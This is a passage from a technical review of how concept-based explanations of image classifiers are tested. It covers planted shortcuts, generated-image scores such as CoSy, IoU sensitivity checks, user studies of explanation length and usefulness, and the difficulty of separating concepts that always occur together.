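The researchers made another dataset, without added text, by selecting photographs in which all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away. SECA linked "hair" to "female" and "neck", "cheek", "jaw" and "nose" to "male", with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 for hair and neck. "Hair AND NOT nose" scored higher than "hair" alone. The NOT is informative here because a head with hair and no visible nose is seen from behind. With the unselected photographs, hair length mattered, but "hair" itself was not significant.

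This bias is more realistic than a stamp, but the right answer is less exact. The researchers know that the photographs differ in orientation but not whether the network responds to noses, jaws or just skin. ACE returned "light-brown skin" for the men, which also fits the planted bias. It is therefore a matter of judgement how many of the listed concepts count as correct.

In both kinds of dataset, the evidence that the networks learned the bias is indirect. Balayn and colleagues relied on a training accuracy close to 1, which a large network can also reach by memorising photographs. A test with the stamps swapped between photographs of men and women would have been more convincing.

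The planted shortcuts also separated the labels perfectly, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine dozens of weaker cues. Recovering these shortcuts shows that SECA can find a dominant cue, but not how many weak ones it misses. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure completeness without knowing everything the model has learned.

### Networks that never learned the shortcut

An explanation method can easily find a concept that is perfectly correlated with the label, even if the method takes little account of the network. A good test therefore needs a network that did not learn to use that concept as a shortcut, to check whether the method still reports the concept.

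In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran this test on skin-cancer photographs. They inserted a microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma pictures, from 0% to 90%, and trained a network on each version. They also measured how much of each network's accuracy depended on the lens, so they knew how strong the shortcut was.

The network trained without any lenses can't have learned to use them. Rane and colleagues examined it with photographs in which the lens appeared mostly on melanomas. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a layer's activations. As the link between lens and melanoma in these photographs grew stronger, the probe's score for the lens rose to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Two kinds of concept vector, including the kind TCAV uses, also gave the lens high scores. All three methods produced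 these scores because of a property of the test photographs, even though the network didn't rely on the lens.

With ICON, the method introduced in the same paper, the lens's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. ICON divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and classes at once. If two concepts vary together, the stronger one gets the shared part. Across the ten networks, the lens's share in the final scores rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut became stronger.

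ICON's rule can give a stronger concept the share that belongs to a weaker one the network really uses. The method also scores concepts one at a time, so the test provides little evidence about AND and NOT. In simulated pictures with known answers, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the best alternative's 0.39 but still far from exact.

### Hiding a concept

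In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much a classifier relied on a concept by blacking it out in a photograph and recording how much the class probability changed. They averaged this change over 100 photographs per concept, ranked the concepts by it, and compared the ranking with those from other methods. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across three networks, TCAV reached 0.19 to 0.32 on photographs of faces and 0.03 to 0.12 on everyday scenes.

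The paper's own method agreed best with the reference ranking, but it also works by hiding concepts, which gives it an advantage. The paper acknowledges this and includes a further experiment to address it. TCAV's low scores don't depend on that advantage, but TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step along a concept vector and may rank concepts differently for that reason alone.

A network may also react to the patch itself, so *ConEx* adds a test with FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails researchers can remove cleanly. Removing each part gives a reference value for it, but only at this level of detail.

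### Planting a combination

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests explanations against whole rules. It uses artificial pictures, each containing some of 16 abstract patterns. Six rules, two for each of three classes, determine the label. Each rule involves eight patterns, and every picture satisfies exactly one rule, so researchers know which rule an explanation should give.

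However, the rules describe how the researchers made the pictures. A trained network may have found a shorter rule that gives the same results, as the Neural Logic Network did when it found two different sets of rules for tic-tac-toe. The test also doesn't rule out that the network uses something in the backgrounds.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, avoid this uncertainty by building classifiers that rely on chosen attributes. They combine an object detector with a second model that lowers the score if an attribute is missing. The main benchmark has 130 of these classifiers. Ten more depend on two attributes each, such as one that gives benches a full score only if they are wooden and on a beach.

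An AI agent then has to discover the attributes. It proposes a hypothesis, generates or edits pictures to test it, and draws a conclusion. Finally, it generates pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and starts again if the scores don't match. It found both attributes in 80% of cases when the classifier required both (AND), but in only 20% when either was enough (OR). An agent without the final check never found both.

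There were only five classifiers of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but the difference has a plausible cause. For an AND hypothesis, the agent generates pictures with only one of the attributes, and their low scores show that the other is necessary. For OR, wooden benches already score high, so the agent probably stops looking for another attribute. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and newer models may do better. The agent also did worse with unlikely biases, such as an apron detector that prefers men, and the researchers suspect that its expectations limited its hypotheses.

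A test can reject a correct explanation because of its wording. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) planted eight pairs of features, including empty against filled shapes. The method identified "loops" and "spots" as important, but not "empty" and "filled". A strict comparison of words would have counted this as a failure, though the method had found the right difference.

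### Generating pictures from a description

The tests so far need a planted answer, which an ordinary neuron doesn't have. *CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues, works for any neuron in an image model with a description in words:

1. Put the description into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept, and let an image generator produce 50 pictures.
2. Record the neuron's average activation on each of these pictures and on ordinary control photographs.
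3. Compare the two groups.

One score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the two groups' average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the procedure on output neurons, whose classes they knew. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the network, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. For neurons in the layer before the output, the description methods INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.73 and 0.96, while a third method, MILAN, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into pictures, so a low score may partly reflect the limits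 of the image generator.

*CoSy* doesn't handle NOT specially. A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" would go into the prompt as ordinary text, and a generator that ignored the "not", as CLIP often does, would produce images of blue water. *CoSy* doesn't measure how often this happens, because it limited INVERT to single concepts. Even with a better prompt, "water" and "water AND NOT blue" could both score well, because ordinary control photographs contain little blue water. A proper test would compare the neuron's activation on blue water with its activation on brown or green water.

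Explanations that use broad terms may also be hard to test with generated pictures. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and the broader terms above them, up to "entity", and found that pictures for broad terms were not consistently more varied than those for narrow ones. Pictures generated for "animal" may therefore show only a few kinds of animal, and the neuron's response to them is weak evidence of how it responds to other kinds.

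### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, 2026) use generated pictures to score descriptions and remove bad ones. They first select neurons with a clear preference, meaning those whose activation at the 99th percentile is at least about ten times the median. For each neuron, they crop the 20 most activating pictures to the active region and group similar crops. CLIP then picks the two concepts from a list that best fit each group.

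To test whether a neuron responds to a concept, researchers use an image generator to produce pictures of it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of a set of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both concepts came from pictures that strongly activated the neuron.

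For ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But the researchers calculated the 86% after discarding every concept whose rate was below the initial average. If four concepts have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, this raises the average from 60% to 85% without improving any description. Without this verification step, the method's average was 73%, so about half of its advantage over CLIP-Dissect remains. Part of that may come from leaving out neurons with no clear preference.

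Results also depend on how well the generator can depict the subject. The average was 75% for a network trained on satellite pictures and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated satellite pictures looked little like real ones.

A high activation rate means that the description predicts the neuron's response to new pictures. Something else in the pictures may still cause the response, since a prompt for a curly coat will usually produce a picture of a whole dog. Ji and colleagues also switched off single neurons. Removing one that responds to cats' eyes mainly lowered the accuracy for cats and their relatives, which shows that the neuron affects the labels but doesn't establish that it detects eyes.

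The grouping step helps with neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because each of those things gets its own test. There is no corresponding test for a concept that lowers a neuron's activation.

### Scores that don't notice a wrong explanation

Even with good pictures, the score may not reflect errors in the explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets.

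| Explanation | Activating pictures that show the concept | Pictures of the concept that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Only the IoU identifies "pet" as the right concept, because the first percentage can't distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

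The researchers turned this into two checks for any score. In the missing labels test, they randomly delete half the labels of the right concept for a neuron, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random labels until the concept has twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 scores did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

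Asking people whether a description fits the pictures that activate a neuron most fails the extra labels test completely. They see only those pictures, so they can't notice that "animal" also covers bears. The human ratings in Network Dissection have this weakness.

Both of *CoSy*'s scores fail the missing labels test. Removing labels lowered the AUC for only 53% of neurons and the MAD for 60%. Rare concepts explain much of this. Suppose ten of 10,000 photographs show a concept, and the neuron responds equally to those ten and less to everything else. If five of the ten lose their label, the AUC drops only from 1 to 0.99975 (counting ties as half), because those five are a tiny part of the 9,995 photographs now in the control group. The IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

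For generated pictures, this insensitivity is partly useful. Some of the unlabelled control photographs may show the concept, which would lower a sensitive score even if the description were correct. But the insensitivity also allows a description such as "pug" to score well for a neuron that responds to all dogs. The activation rate of Ji and colleagues corresponds to the second percentage in the pet example and has the same bias. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures to check whether the concept activates the neuron, and ordinary labelled pictures to check how much of the neuron's activity the concept covers.

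These tests also apply to combinations of concepts. The explanation "river" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to "water OR river". An explanation is too broad if it leaves out a necessary NOT clause, or if it is "bird" when the neuron responds only to flying birds. A score that passes both tests can detect these errors if the pictures include the relevant cases. Passing is only a minimum requirement. IoU passes, but it gives equal scores to two formulas that differ only in a NOT clause when that clause makes no difference for any picture in the data.

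Good scores can also rank methods differently. In Kopf and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT did slightly better than CLIP-Dissect on AUC (0.96 against 0.95) but worse on MAD (4.62 against 4.98). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines eight measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model and argues that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what should match. Before choosing a score, a researcher has to decide whether the explanation should predict activations, cover all of a neuron's behaviour or identify causes.

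### What each test can judge

The table includes three tests from earlier sections: inserting patches, erasing concepts from a representation and asking people to find the odd one out.

| Test | What a good result shows | Combinations | Absence | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering planted stamps with SECA | Association that matches a known shortcut | Yes, if planted | Yes, if planted | Partly (text or its colour) |
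| Using a network that never saw the shortcut | The method doesn't mistake association for reliance | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hiding a concept in the picture | Causal effect on the output | Possible, by hiding several | Yes, if hiding a concept raises another class's score | Only parts that a mask can isolate |
| An agent that generates and edits pictures | Prediction on new pictures, and causal effect if an edit changes one thing | AND often, OR rarely | Possible, but not a planted category | Partly |
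| *CoSy* | Prediction on new pictures | Not tested | No | Misses explanations that are too narrow |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | Prediction on new pictures | Tests alternatives separately | No | Misses explanations that are too narrow |
| IoU or correlation on labelled pictures | Association | Yes | Only as a pattern in the labels | Yes |
| Inserting patches | Causal effect on a neuron or label | Rarely | Yes | Depends on the patch |
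| Erasing concepts from a representation | Causal effect inside the network | Yes | Yes, but signs are hard to interpret | Depends on the vocabulary |
| Odd-one-out studies | People see a coherent group | No | No | Shows uniformity, not use |

None of these tests fully covers a claim such as "a stripe without a light makes the classifier predict 'van'". Testing it requires images of the same vehicle in four versions: with both concepts, with each one alone and with neither. If adding a light lowers the "van" score by the same amount with and without the stripe, "NOT light" describes the effect and the stripe is unnecessary. If the light matters only when there is a stripe, the combination is justified. Image editors can produce these versions, but each edit has to leave the rest of the vehicle unchanged.

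## What people can use, and how results depend on the data

An explanation that passes such tests on one collection of photographs may still change when somebody repeats the analysis with another, or may be too long for people to apply. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied both problems and whether networks can easily learn the concepts that explanations mention.

### One network, two probing datasets

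They explained a single ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden with labels for objects and parts. One was ADE20K, with 19,733 pictures, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. These were some of the concepts with the largest weights when they fitted weighted sums to the classifier's labels:

| Predicted scene | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
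| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns use the same classifier, so the dog in the cornfield explanation comes from the pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. The Pascal "bedrooms" tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around it, while ADE20K shows whole bedrooms.

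Neuron labels also changed with the dataset. Network Dissection found a label for 123 neurons with both datasets, and about half of them got very different labels (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels, which suggests that most of them don't respond to both concepts. This isn't conclusive, because a concept can also score low if it rarely appears in the dataset.

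For TCAV, the researchers compared the vectors from the two datasets for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet most of the vectors detected their concept well within their own dataset. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same pictures, and which one TCAV finds depends on what else the pictures show.

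Results also depend on the pictures used as the contrast to a concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks in a skin lesion. The vectors detected their concepts with 50–65% accuracy, close to guessing, when the contrast was random skin photographs. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the contrast was photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. The two kinds of vector also mean different things, because only the second contrasts a feature with its known absence.

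A probing dataset that is badly matched to the classifier can produce explanations that score well but make no sense. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed their bird classifier with ADE20K's everyday scenes, the formulas for the highest activations included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22). These scores are high for a neuron, but neither concept is relevant to telling birds apart. Participants in their user study rated the relevance of these explanations at 1.51 out of 5.

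### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The explanation "It's a bathroom because it has a toilet and a shower" is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms, because it suggests that the network recognises the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a ResNet-18. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common ones are comparable.

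The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation scored 39.9% (toilet), 18.8% (shower), 12.6% (countertop), 11.1% (bathtub) and 9.6% (screen door). For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five main concepts was harder to learn than the scene.

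The comparison favours the classes because the scene classifier was trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept classifiers were linear additions to a network trained for something else, and some of them may have had barely more than ten positive examples. A concept can therefore score low because it has too few labels, even if the network represents it well. However, the researchers got similar results with activations from a scene network. They advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they call a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

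### Checking 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The third part was an experiment with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The page used the ticks to calculate scores for four scenes, with weighted sums like the golf-course formula. Participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

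| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that participants found | Correct scene | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the groups with concepts, "correct scene" means the participants' ticks gave the highest score to the scene the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

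With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, but the predictions hardly changed. Concepts had little or no advantage over example pictures, which took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a second task, in which participants chose the explanation length they preferred after seeing how many of the network's predictions each length got right. Among them, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Participants weren't given 64 concepts in the first task, so the experiment doesn't show that performance breaks down beyond 32. They also had little experience of machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation if it got more predictions right.

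Methods that search for the best fit, by contrast, favour more detailed explanations. Mu and Andreas's neuron formulas fitted better with up to ten concepts than with one, and fine labels give a developer more information about what to fix. But a score such as IoU rises with any improvement in fit, even if readers make more mistakes with the explanation.

The experiment can't show how to balance a formula's length against how often it reproduces the network's labels, because it included only photographs for which the formula gives the network's label when every concept is ticked correctly. Suppose a formula with 8 concepts reproduces 70% of a network's labels and one with 32 reproduces 90%. A reader who makes no mistakes would predict the labels much better with the longer formula. Real readers miss over 40% of its concepts, and nobody in this experiment saw the photographs on which the two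 formulas disagree, so we can't tell whether they would also do better with it.

Long lists of concepts can also make the explanation methods less accurate. In simulated pictures, Rane and colleagues increased the number of candidate concepts from 5 to 100. The error of their method, ICON, stayed near 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the errors of all the methods they compared it with rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

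### Predicting what a classifier will do

A larger experiment tested prediction more directly. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, find a few neurons whose contributions are enough to reproduce a label, then blur parts of the photograph until a neuron's activation crosses a threshold. The explanation shows the part that made the difference. Participants studied examples with explanations and the network's labels, then predicted its labels for new photographs without any explanation. These are the average accuracies over three sessions, from 465 people divided among five conditions, four of which appear here:

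| Task | No explanation | ACE | *CRAFT* | *VisionLogic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 68% | 69% | 61% | 85% |
| Otters and beavers | 89% | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 86% | 80% | 78% | 84% |

Concept-based explanations can help people predict a classifier's output, but often they don't. In the first task, *VisionLogic* did significantly better than every alternative. In the second, the paper reports that *VisionLogic* differed significantly from ACE and *CRAFT*, but doesn't report a significant difference from having no explanation. None of the methods helped people predict the classifier's output for the foxes.

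*CRAFT*'s result for huskies and wolves is surprising because it had raised accuracy from 62% to 94% in its original study. Geng and colleagues adapted the picture sets and reran all the methods, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that a good result in one user study may not carry over to other pictures.

*VisionLogic*'s explanations are short, with a median of one selected neuron per photograph for ResNet-50 and between three and seven for three other networks. But Geng and colleagues didn't vary this number, so their experiment doesn't show whether brevity caused the gains.

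### Judging whether a classifier is right

Users often need to know whether to believe a particular prediction. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed 50 people photographs with the concepts a bottleneck model had used. Each concept had a number for its contribution, green if the concept supported the predicted class and red if it opposed it. Participants rated how likely the prediction was to be right.

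Participants' trust closely followed the share of listed concepts that were really in the picture (correlation 0.94). It did not follow the models' accuracy. That correlation was −0.47, which is compatible with no relationship because the published p-values imply only eight models. A more accurate model can have a smaller share of correct concepts. One bird model was right 83.2% of the time, but only 15% of the roughly 51 concepts it used per picture were correct. Another was right 77.5% of the time and used about 11 concepts per picture, 54% of them correct. People would probably trust the second model more, although the first makes fewer mistakes. The paper's main results are about trust, so they don't establish whether the explanations helped participants spot wrong predictions.

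Other recent studies test whether people recognise the concepts at all, which is an earlier step. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, improve a method called MCD, which represents a concept by several directions in the network's activations instead of one. They add a segmentation model that cuts pictures along the outlines of objects and parts. In their study, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted and matched it to one of five concepts, each shown as a group of example pictures.

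Participants' accuracy was 70% with the new method, 43% with ACE and 31% with the original MCD, where guessing would give 20%. They called 50% of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's, but matched MCD's correctly less often. The researchers explain that MCD's concepts for a class were so alike that people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. Listing several concepts is of little use if they look the same. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20% and didn't ask participants to predict the classifier's labels.

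*ConEx* uses the same kind of matching task. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable single concepts were. For *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked out the image that didn't belong and named concepts. No one in these studies was asked to correct a classifier.

None of these studies tested NOT clauses either. The red concepts in Panousis and Marcos's study come closest, but a red concept is something the model detects in the picture that counts against the class, whereas "NOT light" refers to something absent. The weighted sums in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment could contain negative weights, but the page calculated the totals, so participants didn't have to interpret the minus signs. It is therefore unknown whether people who read "stripe AND NOT light" would predict the right label for a striped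 van with a light on its roof.

### Irrelevant features in a combination

Combinations of concepts also cause readers difficulty when an explanation consists of pictures. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. The explanation was five other pictures. If the AI used a feature, all five shared it with the original picture, and if not, only two or three did.

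| Feature | Average rating if all five pictures shared it | Average rating if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so an AI that relied on it should have got lower ratings. But 40 of the 59 participants rated the AI about the same with a constant or a varied background, while 14 preferred a constant background and only 5 a varied one. All 59 had watched a video explaining that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will work on other scenes.

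The ratings don't show whether participants failed to notice the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind. Either way, a shortcut is harder to catch when it appears alongside sensible features. A written list that included "background" would at least mention it, but no participant in this study saw such a list.

### Concepts that always occur together

Sometimes even a perfectly attentive reader can't tell which feature matters, because the pictures don't contain the answer. Suppose that every shark in a collection is in water, that no other photograph shows water, and that the classifier labels exactly these photographs "shark". Four rules then fit equally well:

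| Photograph | In the collection? | shark | water | shark AND water | shark OR water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark in water | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No shark, no water | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Water without a shark | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shark on the dry deck of a boat | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers for the last two rows, so only photographs of these missing kinds can distinguish the rules. More photographs of the first two kinds would not help, however many there were. The same gap in the data leaves some NOT clauses untested.

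Weighted sums have the same problem. Each photograph in the collection gets the same score whether the weights for "shark" and "water" are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. A penalty on the total size of the weights doesn't favor any of these choices, because the total is 2 in each case.

A few photographs that show one concept without the other break only part of the tie. Suppose 100 of 300 photographs get the label "shark", all with a shark in water, and two of the others show water alone. "Shark" then has a Cramér's V of 1 and "water" has 0.985, so ranking "shark" above "water" depends on those two photographs and on whether annotators marked the water in them. "Shark AND water" still ties with "shark", because no photograph shows a shark out of water.

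Outlining the concepts in an image helps identify which one best fits the region where a neuron is active. If the neuron fires on the shark's pixels and not on the water's, "shark" fits better. But the outlines can't rule out that the neuron fires on sharks only when there is water around them.

Concept vectors merge in a similar way. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' artificial datasets, every triangle was red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became almost as similar as repeated versions of the same vector.

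A concept that a network doesn't use can also score as important if it often appears with one that the network does use. Rane and colleagues took a network that had learned to treat a microscope lens as a sign of melanoma, and examined it with photographs in which a timestamp often appeared with the lens. No training picture had a timestamp, but linear probes gave the timestamp a higher score the more often it appeared with the lens. With one kind of concept vector, the timestamp's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% of the total, depending on the set of photographs. With ICON, it stayed below 1%.

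### Choosing the pictures and the length

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the training data. To measure the resemblance, they keep the network but retrain its last layer on the probing pictures to reproduce the original labels. If the network's own activations can't reproduce the labels well, a list of concepts is unlikely to do better. The retrained layer reproduced 63.7% of the scene labels with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. For a bird classifier and test pictures from its own collection, it reproduced 89.3%.

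Following this advice makes it harder to separate concepts that occur together. If the training pictures show sharks only in water, a closely matched probing dataset will too. It can be used to show how the classifier behaves on familiar pictures, but not which of the two concepts the classifier needs. Testing that requires adding pictures of sharks out of water and of water without sharks, which can be found, edited or generated, but the classifier may react to how unusual these pictures are.

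Statistical corrections such as ICON can help when the overlap is incomplete. ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can be a sign that the list is inadequate. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes concept vectors towards right angles to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer point towards their concepts. If two concepts always occur together, users can't confirm from the data that the separated vectors represent the right things.

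Using fewer concepts is easier, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest staying below 32. But a shorter list can leave out a concept that fits the data as well as one it keeps. If "shark" and "water" fit equally well, for example, a formula with only "shark" suggests more certainty than the evidence supports. It would be safer to print both as alternatives and note that the pictures don't distinguish between them.

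A display could also show an overview first and the details on request. An auditor might start with "background" and "parts of the animal", then open "background" to find water, grass and plates. La Rosa and Gilpin's method already lets users choose the level of detail for a neuron, and SECA's fine labels can be joined with OR. The overview would have to separate concepts with opposite effects, since merging them can cancel out their scores. None of the user studies above compared such a display with a single list, so it is not yet known whether it helps readers.
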